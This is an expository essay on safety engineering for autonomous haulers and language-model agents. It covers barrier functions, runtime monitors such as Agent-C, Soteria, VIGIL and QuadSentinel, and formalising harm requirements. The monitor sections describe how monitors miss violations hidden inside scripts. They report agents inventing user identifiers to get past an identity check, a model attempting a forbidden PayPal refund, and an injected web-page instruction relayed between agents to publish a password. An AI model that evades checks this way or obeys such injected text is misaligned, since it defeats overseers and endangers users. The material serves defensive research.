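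Suppose an empty hauler travels at 5 metres per second, takes half a second to detect a person and start braking, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres before braking and 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres while braking, or 8.75 metres in 0.5 + 5 / 2 = 3 seconds. The surveyor, walking towards the hauler at 1.6 metres per second, covers 4.8 metres in that time, so the hauler must begin to react when she is at least 8.75 + 4.8 = 13.55 metres away.

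If it begins at 13 metres, it touches her while still moving at about 0.6 metres per second. If it begins at 10 metres, it hits her at about 2.5 metres per second. The table gives the distance for three speeds.

| Hauler's speed | Distance it needs to stop | Time it needs to stop | Distance she walks meanwhile | Distance at which it must begin to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 1.5 s | 2.4 m | 4.4 m |
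| 5 m/s | 8.75 m | 3 s | 4.8 m | 13.55 m |
| 8 m/s | 20 m | 4.5 s | 7.2 m | 27.2 m |

The safe set thus limits how fast a hauler may go where it can't see far. If a heap of soil hides everything more than 12 metres ahead, the limit is about 4.5 metres per second, even when nobody is there. The distances also depend on her assumed walking speed. If she ran towards the hauler at 4 metres per second, it would need 20.75 metres instead of 13.55.

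A reachability calculation for the next two seconds can show that no collision will happen in that time, but the hauler may already be unable to prevent one in the third second. A hauler in the safe set can avoid collisions indefinitely by always choosing actions that keep it in the set.

### A loaded hauler close behind

Suppose that a loaded hauler follows the empty one at the same speed. It takes one second to react when the machine in front starts to slow, and because of its load it slows by only 1 metre per second every second. It therefore needs 5 × 1 + 5² / (2 × 1) = 17.5 metres to stop. The empty hauler travels only 6.25 metres after its brakes take hold, so the gap between them must be at least 17.5 − 6.25 = 11.25 metres to avoid a collision.

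If the gap between the haulers is only 8 metres and the surveyor appears 15 metres ahead, the empty hauler can stop about 1.5 metres short of her. Just under a second later, the loaded hauler hits it from behind at about 2.5 metres per second and may push it into her. The empty hauler could avoid this by braking more gently, at about 1.3 metres per second squared, but it would then have to begin reacting when she was about 19 metres away. At 15 metres, no way of braking avoids both her and the loaded hauler.

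A hauler that checked only its distance to the surveyor would have classified 15 metres as safe. The safe set for the two machines consists of joint states in which both the distance ahead and the gap behind are large enough. The empty hauler can't widen the gap behind it without speeding up towards whatever is ahead, so it depends on the loaded hauler to keep its distance. A contract between the haulers could require this.

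Communication reduces the distance the haulers need between them. If the empty hauler radios as soon as it decides to brake, the loaded one does not have to wait to see it slowing. Both reaction times then start together, and the required gap falls to 17.5 − 8.75 = 8.75 metres. But with that gap, a lost message could cause a collision.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers can build a safe set into a machine's software with a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. The software allows only actions that satisfy

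d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. In words: *h* may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts inside the set therefore never leaves it.

In one dimension, let *d* be the hauler's distance from a surveyor who is standing still, and let *h* = *d* − 5, so that the edge of the set is five metres from her. When the hauler drives towards her at speed *v*, *h* falls at rate *v*, and the condition becomes

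*v* ≤ α(*d* − 5)

With α = 0.4, the hauler may drive at up to 5 metres per second when it is 17.5 metres away, 2 metres per second at 10 metres and 0.4 metres per second at 6 metres. The planning software can choose any speed up to the limit, and the barrier function intervenes only when the planned speed exceeds that limit.

A larger α lets the hauler keep its speed for longer. With α = 0.8, it could drive at 5 metres per second until it was 11.25 metres away, but it would then have to slow by 4 metres per second every second, which is twice what its brakes can manage. An *h* is useful only if the machine has an action that satisfies the condition in every state of the set. (The example also ignores the half-second delay and her walking, both of which would require a larger margin.)

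### Asking the neighbours for help

One machine's actions may not be enough to satisfy the condition, as with the two haulers. Butler and Paré (2024), in *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems*, use a collaborative barrier function, in which the actions of neighbouring agents also count. An agent is safe if it can satisfy

*a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c* ≥ 0

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the actions of its *n* neighbours and each *a* measures how much that neighbour's action affects the agent's safety. The term *c* covers the agent's own action and everything that would happen without any action. For the empty hauler, the loaded one's braking would be one of the *u*'s, and *c* would include how hard the empty one brakes itself.

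The agents settle their actions in rounds. Each agent works out the largest *c* it can achieve. If that leaves a deficit, it asks its neighbours to commit to making up the difference, and they rule out any actions that would break the commitment. This may leave a neighbour with a deficit of its own, which it passes on in the next round. The rounds continue until no deficit remains. In earlier work, Butler and Paré gave conditions under which this process finds a safe action for every agent, if there is one.

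A neighbour may then fail to do what it promised. Butler and Paré measure non-compliance as the help an agent requested minus the help it received, summed over all its neighbours. They prove that the agent can still stay safe if this non-compliance is no larger than its reserve, which is the most the agent could do for itself minus what it told its neighbours it could do.

The size of the reserve depends on two numbers that play the same role as α. If they are small, the agent starts to act while it is still far from the edge of its safe set, asks for more help than it needs and keeps some of its ability unused. If they exceed a certain threshold, the agent has no reserve, and any shortfall can make it unsafe.

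A similar reserve would help on the building site. If mud reduced the loaded hauler's braking from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, it would need a gap of about 14.4 metres instead of 11.25. An empty hauler that had requested 15 metres would avoid a collision, but one that had requested exactly 11.25 would be hit from behind.

The paper simulates an epidemic in three connected populations. Each population had a limit on the share of its people who could be infected at once (10, 12 and 18 per cent) and could speed up recovery to stay below it. At time 10, the researchers cut the maximum boost to recovery from 0.75 to 0.6 in all three. The first population then exceeded its limit if the two numbers were large, but all three stayed within their limits if the numbers were small.

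The cut weakened every population's own ability as well as its neighbours', so the simulation does not isolate the effect of a broken commitment. It also contained no robots and no measurement noise. An agent that keeps a reserve by asking for more than it needs uses up its neighbours' capacity while leaving its own idle. If every hauler demanded a gap of 30 metres, fewer loads would reach the tip. Butler and Paré also assume that agents fail by accident, and they leave deliberately broken commitments to future work.

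### What a monitor can enforce

Designers often can't calculate a safe set for the whole group, or don't trust the agents' software to stay inside it. They can then add runtime enforcement, in which a monitor separate from the agents checks each action before it takes effect and blocks it if it would break a rule. This works only if the monitor detects every relevant event and the agents can't bypass it.

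*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Fred Schneider's result that a monitor able only to watch a system and halt it can enforce safety properties but no others. For example, such a monitor can enforce "no hauler enters the lane without the token" by stopping a hauler that is about to do so, but it can't enforce "the load eventually arrives", because halting the hauler would prevent the load from arriving.

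A monitor that halts machines can only prevent violations that some machine's next action would cause, so it can't enforce every safety property. "The load arrives within thirty minutes" is a safety property, but the monitor can't stop time, and stopping the hauler won't bring the load to the tip. The monitor also can't stop the surveyor from walking.

A monitor that checks separation, such as the one that Farrell and colleagues describe from the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), has to intervene at a large enough distance. Suppose that a monitor on the building site enforced the rule that a moving hauler stays five metres from the surveyor, and ordered the hauler to brake only when the distance fell below five metres. If the hauler were moving at 5 metres per second and the surveyor were walking towards it, it would hit her at nearly 4.5 metres per second. To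 keep the rule, the monitor would have to give the order at 13.55 + 5 = 18.55 metres. It has to intervene at the edge of the safe set, so somebody must first work out where that edge is.

Software actions are easier to guard in this respect. A payment can wait several seconds while a monitor checks it, but a hauler keeps moving during the check.

### Enforcing the order of actions

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. Many rules for these agents concern the order of actions. For example, a shop's agent may have to identify a customer before it looks up an order. Whether the lookup breaks the rule depends on what the agent did before it, much as whether driving into the lane is allowed depends on who holds the token.

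Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor called Agent-C for such rules. It keeps a trace of all tool calls, their results and relevant facts from the tools' records. While the language model is still writing its next call, Agent-C adds that call to the trace and checks the extended trace against the rules using a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If the call would break a rule, the model has to write a different call.

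The tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account and threatens to complain. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, tried to refund the PayPal account although its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a human.

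With Agent-C, conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent kept the rules, rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed successfully also rose slightly, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Models with public weights averaged 38 per cent conformance with no guard, 74 per cent with DynaGuard (a guard that relies on another language model), 82 per cent with the rule-based monitor AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

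### Checking the plan before the first action

A monitor that blocks a bad action may leave the agent with no acceptable alternative. For example, an airline's agent that has cancelled a booking can't always restore it when the monitor blocks the next step. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent first write a complete plan, including what it will do in each case. A verification program checks that every route through the plan follows the rules and that the agent can't get stuck on any of them.

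In their example, the plan for cancelling a reservation checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but not whether any of the flights has already taken place. The verification program rejects this plan before the agent calls any tools. While the agent works, a monitor also checks every call, and if it blocks one, the agent can see from the plan which alternatives remain.

He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in a shop and 43 involving files, documents and a computer's command line. They used four language models and compared Soteria with unguarded agents and three existing guards, including AgentSpec. Soteria reached 100 per cent conformance with every model on all three sets of tasks, while no other method exceeded 93 per cent. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in the test.

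| Tasks | Completed without a guard, violations ignored | Completed without a guard and without a violation | Best existing method, no violation | Soteria, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. This seems right in customer service, where the verified plan also helps the agent do the job. But in the last row, the unguarded agent completed 30.2 per cent of the tasks if violations are ignored, compared with 18.6 per cent for Soteria, so someone who cares only about completing tasks would still have a reason to switch the guard off.

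With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, agents that had verified plans but no monitor still committed 12 violations in the 50 airline tasks, because a language model does not always follow its plan and some plans were only partly verified. Adding the monitor reduced the number of violations to zero.

The plan is useful for rules that a monitor can't enforce by halting. For example, one rule for the file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. A monitor can block a write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria checks that every successful route through the plan includes this step, and at the end of the task it checks that no required step of this kind is still undone.

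### Violations spread over many steps

Agent-C and Soteria use rules that people have written or checked for a particular set of tools. VIGIL, a monitor by Li and colleagues, is meant for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions and programs from many suppliers, each with its own rules in ordinary language. A language model translates the rules into formulas, and a constraint solver checks the agent's trace against them.

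One example concerns software for a self-driving car. A program estimates how the camera has moved, and another uses the estimate to pick out moving objects in the video. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but in a recorded run the agent skipped this step and validated only the final output's format, which was correct. Each action was permissible on its own, but the car's planning software might have received a picture in which a pedestrian counted as background.

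To test VIGIL, the researchers collected 152 runs by real agents, of which 72 violated a rule and 80 did not.

| Monitor | Violating runs detected (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which permits only listed tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which checks each proposed action | 34 | 12 |

On two other collections, where a single action usually revealed the violation, VIGIL beat its best rival by less than half a percentage point on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. VIGIL's advantage thus comes from remembering earlier steps.

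The remaining errors show where such monitors fail. In one missed case, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file without the check that the rules required in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the monitor detected only the start of the script. A monitor on the building site would have the same difficulty with a hauler that reported "trip completed" but not its positions along the way.

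Speed would be another obstacle. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average, with about 4 seconds spent translating the rules and 0.27 on the check itself. Designers can translate the rules in advance, but a hauler moving at 5 metres per second travels 1.35 metres during the check alone. The distance at which the hauler must begin to react would grow by that much, plus the distance the surveyor walks in the same time.

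### Guarding a group of software agents

In a group, one agent can cause another to do harm by sending it a message. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to publish a password, and passes them on to a second agent that has access to the password. A monitor that checks only actions would have to catch the second agent as it published the password.

*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that checks agents' actions and the messages between them. The guard has four parts. The first keeps a list of facts that are currently true, such as "this text contains sensitive information". The second checks those facts against rules, such as "never publish sensitive information". The third keeps a risk score for each agent, based on its recent behaviour, and the fourth allows or blocks the message or action. When the guard blocks something, it sends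 the agent the reason so that the agent can correct itself.

QuadSentinel was tested with GPT-4o models on 176 harmful tasks and harmless variants of them, carried out by a group of cooperating agents called Magentic-One. It blocked 85.2 per cent of the unsafe cases and 2.3 per cent of the safe ones. Two earlier guards, ShieldAgent and GuardAgent, blocked 3.9 and 4.1 per cent of the safe cases, but they guarded a single language model instead of the group, so the comparison is not quite fair. QuadSentinel added about a third to the running time.

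About one unsafe case in seven still got through. Another version, in which the first decision to block was final instead of going to a more capable model for review, stopped every unsafe case but also blocked 34.1 per cent of the safe ones. That might be acceptable for heavy machines, but a site manager whose haulers stopped needlessly on every third trip would soon want to switch the system off.

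Parts of the guard are language models, so a cleverly written message might deceive them too. Yang and colleagues use fixed instructions and treat all outside text as data to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge it remains.

### Early warnings and the 65 per cent figure

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of language-model agents. It describes runtime monitoring as the most mature enforcement method and reports that monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37 per cent in one study of household agents.

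*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to intervene before a rule is in danger. The monitor represents each situation as a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts how often one situation led to another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the stove was off with the agent in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on in the next situation 31 of those times, a probability of about 17 per cent. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the agent is to stay safe from now on, and intervenes if the result falls below a threshold.

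The 65.37 per cent is the reduction in unsafe behaviour when this monitor prompts agents to reconsider, compared with the same agents without any monitor. About 35 of every 100 instances of unsafe behaviour would therefore remain, and the agents completed only 80.4 per cent as many tasks as before. A stricter version, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but reduced task completion further. The survey quotes the figure correctly, but without this context readers could conclude that monitoring in general removes two-thirds of the danger.

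Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on simulated driving. It warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead with stricter thresholds. These are the longest warnings, but a designer would need to know the shortest, because the hauler at 5 metres per second needs three seconds' warning every time.

Dantas and colleagues also describe a less encouraging result, which they call the verifier tax. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor stopped 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents looked for another, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an identity check.

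Agent-C and Soteria did much better on the same kind of task, probably because they give the agent a permitted alternative, while a monitor that only refuses leaves the agent to find its own alternative. However, the evidence is limited on both sides. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

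### What 100 per cent conformance means

A conformance of 100 per cent means that the agents kept every written rule. Soteria's monitor and the researchers' scoring use the same kind of formulas, so if the monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, the score will be perfect whether or not the formulas match what the airline meant. He and colleagues report that they corrected wrongly written formulas and added missing ones while checking their results, so before those corrections an agent could have conformed perfectly to a wrong rule.

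The formulas also cover only what appears in a tool call. He and colleagues checked each policy to make sure that every rule about changing data had a formula, provided the rule could be enforced from the record of calls. An agent's score would not drop if it gave a customer false information about her rights without calling a tool.

The same applies to the machines. Even if a monitor perfectly enforced the haulers' original rule for the lane, both haulers could still close in on the surveyor without breaking the rule.

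These perfect scores are still valuable. Once the rules are right, a monitor that blocks every violation is far better than an agent that follows the rules four times out of five. If something still goes wrong, the engineers know to check the rules or what the monitor can observe.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these methods treat stopping as the safe choice. That is justified only if the stopped state is in the safe set.

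Wang and colleagues' main example shows how halting a robot can fail, although they use it for a different purpose. A household robot puts water on to boil, then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel from the porch. It must not be away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If a monitor halts the robot on the porch after nine minutes, the robot does nothing further wrong, but the pot boils dry. The responses that Wang and colleagues suggest all require action. The robot can return to the kitchen, switch the stove off remotely or ask a person for help.

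On the building site, an emergency stop protects the surveyor in most situations, but not if the loaded hauler is too close behind, or if the bank is giving way and the stopped hauler blocks the lane, which is the only way out. A hauler that is leaking fuel when it stops beside the stream keeps polluting the water until it is moved. Some of the robotaxis that Koopman and Widen describe had stopped to avoid a crash and then got in the way of emergency crews.

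A designer can handle some of these cases by choosing another fallback. The leaking hauler could drive to a paved area away from the water before it shuts down, if the route is clear and the leak is slow. But a hauler that keeps moving in an emergency needs working sensors, brakes and steering, and the emergency may be that one of them has failed. It also has to recognise which kind of emergency it is in. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out this kind of fallback when it pulled over.

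It is often easier to keep out of places where stopping would be dangerous. The controller could let a hauler into the lane only if the surveyor has another way out, the machine behind is far enough back and a tow truck could reach the hauler if it broke down. If the hauler then has to stop halfway, it can stay there until somebody comes.

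## Turning "do not harm people" into a formula

A hauler's software can compare speeds, distances and sensor readings with limits, but it can't measure whether it is about to injure somebody. Engineers therefore have to replace "nobody is injured" with a rule about things the machine can detect and control.

### What makes a specification adequate

The software engineering researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an influential account of this step in the 1990s. They hold that a requirement concerns the environment, the part of the world where the machine should have an effect. Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

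Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the computer that controls the lift cannot detect the car's position directly. It can only switch the motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read whether the sensor at each floor is on. Jackson calls such events and states "shared phenomena", because they belong to both the machine and its environment. A specification may mention only shared phenomena, so that a programmer can write the software without knowing anything else about lifts.

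Facts about the lift then connect the specification to the requirement. In Jackson's example, a floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the computer switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

Write *R* for the requirement, *S* for the specification and *E* for the assumptions about the environment. The specification is adequate if

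*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where the sign ⊢ means that *R* follows from *E* and *S* without any further knowledge of the environment.

For a hauler that always drives at 5 metres per second, *R* might be "no hauler hits the surveyor". *S* might be "the hauler brakes fully within half a second of its sensors reporting a person less than 14 metres away". *E* would have to include the assumptions that the sensors report everybody within that distance, that the brakes work as well as they did in the tests, and that the surveyor never moves faster than a walk.

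Any of the three can be wrong. *E* is false if mud weakens the brakes or the surveyor runs. The machines themselves can also make *E* false. Jackson points out that a new system often changes its environment, including people's habits, and that *E* must describe the environment as it will be once the system is working. A surveyor who has learned that haulers always stop for her may start stepping out in front of them.

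*S* can be too weak, for example if a programmer types 4 metres instead of 14. *R* then no longer follows, and a careful check of the deduction would reveal the mistake. *S* can also be impossible for any machine to satisfy. To prevent this, Jackson requires every specification to be reducible to instructions of two forms: "whenever *c* is true, cause *e* within time *t*" and "whenever *c* is true, do not permit *e*". *c* may depend only on the past of the shared phenomena, and the machine must control *e*.

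A proof that *E* and *S* imply *R* cannot show that *R* is wrong, because the formulas contain no record of what the site manager meant. "No hauler hits the surveyor", for example, leaves out the loader, everybody else on the site and any stone that rolls off a load, but it could still follow from *E* and *S*.

Sometimes no specification is adequate. Suppose a customer wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The requirement is easy to write as a formula, but an ordinary lift can't detect who pressed which button, so no program can satisfy it. The customer would have to change the environment. Giving the surveyor a location device is a change of this kind, since it lets the machines detect her position.

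### Four attempts at a formula

The simplest candidate for the site's first requirement forbids all contact:

□ ¬*k*

where *k* means "a machine is touching a person". This rule forbids the surveyor from resting a hand on a parked hauler while she shakes a stone out of her boot. Limiting it to moving machines would allow that, but it would still forbid a rubber mudflap from brushing her sleeve as a hauler creeps past. The rule also permits serious injuries. A rock could fall from an overfilled hauler and break her foot without any machine touching her. If an engineer extends the rule to everything that falls off a machine, a crumb of soil on her jacket becomes a violation. Jackson warns that general statements about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

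A fixed distance seems to avoid these problems:

□ (*d* ≥ 5)

At five metres, no mudflap can brush against the surveyor and most falling rocks will miss her. But *d* depends on her movements as well as the machine's. If she walks up to a parked hauler to read its number plate, she breaks the rule. The hauler could keep the rule only by driving away from her, which might take it into the stream. The formula is not a specification in Jackson's sense, because the machine doesn't control the distance.

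The next attempt applies only to moving machines and makes the distance depend on speed:

□ (*v* > 0 → *d* ≥ *v*²/4 + 0.8*v*)

The term *v*²/4 is the distance the empty hauler covers while braking, and 0.8*v* is the distance the surveyor walks towards it in the same time. The hauler must be at least 2.6 metres from her at 2 metres per second and 10.25 metres at 5 metres per second. To keep the rule, it has to begin reacting half a second earlier. An engineer would also add a margin, because the formula allows the hauler to stop just as it touches her. The surveyor may now approach a parked machine as closely as she likes.

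This rule fails when the hauler doesn't detect the surveyor. The formula refers to her true distance, but the software has only an estimate, and it has none if she is kneeling and it has labelled her as a mound of soil. The hauler then violates the rule, and neither its own software nor a monitor that uses the same camera can detect the violation.

An engineer might therefore restrict the rule to people whom the sensors report. Let *p* mean "the sensors report a person" and let *m* be the measured distance:

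□ ((*p* ∧ *v* > 0) → *m* ≥ *v*²/4 + 0.8*v*)

Every term now refers to something the software can register, so a programmer could implement the rule. But a hauler with mud all over its camera satisfies the rule at any speed. Its sensors never detect anybody, so *p* is always false and the rule holds trivially, as the haulers' original rule did in the lane. The hauler could run over the surveyor without violating the formula, and a manufacturer could improve its compliance record by fitting worse sensors.

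It would be better to require evidence that the way is clear:

□ (*v* > 0 → *q*)

where *q* means "the sensors have just passed a self-test, and they report clear ground for the whole distance the hauler needs". A muddy camera would fail the self-test, and the hauler would have to stop. That is an improvement wherever stopping is safe. It still doesn't help the kneeling surveyor, because a working camera would report the supposed mound as ground that the hauler may drive over.

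No choice of formula removes the dependence on detection, but engineers can make it explicit by including in *E* a statement such as "the sensors recognise 99.99 per cent of people within 30 metres, whether they are standing, kneeling or lying down". They can test that statement separately. If it is false, they know that *R* no longer follows, even though the hauler still obeys its specification.

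### Newtons and metres in place of harm

Jackson recommends describing the environment with a small set of basic terms that people can apply reliably, and defining all other terms from them. For example, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "uncle", "grand-daughter" and "second cousin". Each basic term needs an explanation in ordinary language, which Zave and Jackson call a designation, so even a rigorous formula depends on informal descriptions of its basic terms.

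"Harm" would be a poor basic term because people may disagree about whether it includes a bruise, a fright or hearing loss that appears ten years later. Standards for industrial robots instead set limits on forces, pressures and distances. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, contains such limits for robots that share a workspace with people. It was written for factory robots and does not cover haulers, but its method would also work on a building site.

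Some limits apply when a robot touches somebody. A sustained force, such as a robot arm trapping a hand against a table, may reach 65 newtons on the face and 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, on the chest or hand. A brief impact from which the person can recoil may be twice as strong, except on the head. Pressure is also limited because a sharp corner can injure somebody with little force. These limits draw on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. Pain is a convenient substitute for injury because it usually begins earlier and volunteers can report it.

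Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. The highest permissible speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *μ* combines the two moving masses. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kilograms. A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms gives *μ* = 8 kilograms, so it may hit somebody's chest at up to 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. For a hauler of many tonnes, *μ* is practically 40 kilograms and the limit is 0.28 metres per second. At that speed, the hauler would need more than three and a half minutes to drive through the 60-metre lane, so a contractor would want to keep it away from people instead.

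For that purpose, ISO/TS 15066 has a formula for the separation between a person and a moving robot. It adds up the distance the person may cover before the robot stops, the distance the robot covers before and during braking, and allowances for measurement errors. It also includes how far a hand or foot can reach into a sensor's field before the sensor registers it. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second. For the empty hauler at 5 metres per second, the movements alone add up to 13.55 metres. With half a metre for an outstretched arm and another half for errors in the two positions, the hauler would have to begin reacting when the person is 14.55 metres away.

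In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2 now includes the material from ISO/TS 15066 on contact and separation. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because whether a robot arm can safely work beside people depends on how it is used. An arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

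A force limit improves on the rule against all contact. If it covers forces from the load as well as from the machine, it lets a mudflap brush someone but forbids the falling rock. But it is still a substitute for the requirement. A push of 100 newtons to the chest is within the limit, yet it could knock the surveyor into the stream. The volunteers in Mainz were healthy adults, and a frail visitor might be injured by a smaller force. In Jackson's terms, "forces below the limit injure nobody" is an assumption in *E* and, like any other, may be false.

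### Rules written for human drivers

Traffic law already contains many requirements about not harming people, but they are difficult to turn into specifications. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this with Rule 163 of the British Highway Code. Drivers who have started to overtake should return to the left "as soon as you can", but they must not "cut in".

A formula for this rule needs at least two numbers that the rule doesn't give. "Do not cut in" requires a minimum gap to the overtaken car, perhaps 20 metres, and "as soon as you can" requires a deadline, perhaps two seconds after the gap has opened. Any choice of numbers will be wrong in some situations. In a slow queue, 20 metres may be far too much, and a driver who sees an ambulance approaching should move over earlier than usual.

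Human drivers learn to deal with such cases through practice. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that learners spend much of their time on special cases and that the driving test checks whether they interpret the rules as everyone else does. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* compares the instructor in a driving test to a monitor that checks whether the learner violates the instructor's interpretation of the rules. A program lacks this shared understanding unless somebody supplies it.

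Other rules depend on what somebody else would have done. The Highway Code also asks drivers not to pull out "so as to cause another driver to slow down". Judging whether a car has broken this rule requires knowing whether the other driver would have slowed down anyway. A specification therefore needs assumptions about other drivers, and Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that the safety of the whole system is in doubt if those assumptions are false.

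Rizaldi and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2017 when they formalised German rules on overtaking. One rule is that a driver who moves into the left lane to overtake must not endanger any road user behind. They had to give "endangered" a precise meaning, a step they called "concretisation". They wrote the rules in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Suppose a car at 25 metres per second moves into the left lane ahead of a car that is approaching at 35 metres per second. An engineer might define the second driver as endangered if avoiding a collision requires braking at more than 3 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, the gap must then be at least (35 − 25)² / (2 × 3), or about 17 metres. With a threshold of 2 instead of 3, it must be at least 25 metres. A car that moves over with a gap of 20 metres would therefore keep the rule under the first definition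 but break it under the second. Isabelle can check every deduction from either definition, but it can't determine which one a court would accept.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, their interpretation of the "reasonable care" that the law expects of drivers. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, it consists of five rules, including that a car must not hit another from behind and must be careful where visibility is limited. The researchers define terms such as the minimum safe distance mathematically. Critics object that the rules aim to keep the autonomous car from *causing* accidents, not to prevent accidents altogether. On the building site, a hauler could follow such rules and still hit and injure a surveyor who stepped out carelessly. Its owner might escape blame, but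 the hauler would have violated the requirement that nobody is injured.

Some regulations are much easier to formalise. Under the European Train Control System specification, a "train trip" triggers an emergency brake command that stays in force until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip. An engineer has little to interpret here, because the equipment can register the brake command, the standstill and the acknowledgement, which makes all three shared phenomena in Jackson's sense.

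Webster and colleagues similarly selected rules with fairly clear terms when they used a model checker to examine the control system of an unmanned aircraft. They took three passages from roughly 15,000 words of British air regulations. The first requires two aircraft to turn right if they are approaching head-on and in danger of colliding, the second requires left turns near an aerodrome, and the third forbids taxiing without permission. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* calls formalising the whole document impractical. Rules that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do are especially difficult, because nobody has a formula for such a pilot.

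### Writing requirements in restricted English

Instead of translating free prose, engineers can write requirements in a restricted form of English that a program can convert into logic. FRET, a tool developed at NASA, works in this way. A requirement for the hauler might read:

*Upon person_detected the hauler shall within 3 seconds satisfy stopped.*

The sentence has fixed places for the condition, the component, the deadline and the response, so an engineer can notice a missing deadline more easily than in free prose. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic with time limits. Other programs can then check the formulas, including whether they are realisable, which means that some system could satisfy them whatever its environment does. A realisability check could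 reject the fixed-distance rule □ (*d* ≥ 5) if the model allows the surveyor to walk up to a parked hauler.

Newcomb and Ochoa point out that restricted English also requires engineers to learn the template, the assumptions behind its translation and the cases it doesn't fit. Most industrial requirements are still written in free prose.

Farrell and colleagues describe using FRET for a robot designed to remove debris from space. A service vehicle with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper has to find a suitable place to grip a piece of debris, grasp it and pull it closer without a collision. Their 20 requirements covered the camera's three-dimensional data, the choice of gripping point, collisions, the place of contact and the force of the grip. They checked the system before operation with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and during operation with runtime monitors.

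The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The project also tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed, where hardware limitations caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. FRET gives a requirement a definite meaning, but it could not have prevented these problems, because whether a physical gripper can satisfy a requirement depends on the gripper. A simulator has its own version of *E* built in, and the physical tests showed that parts of it were too optimistic.

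The grasping system in this project already existed when the researchers formalised its requirements. This is common with autonomous machines, so engineers may discover that a requirement is vague or unachievable only after someone has built a machine around it.

### How well language models translate

Language models could spare engineers much of this work, because they accept unrestricted prose and can write formulas. But Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. They report that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

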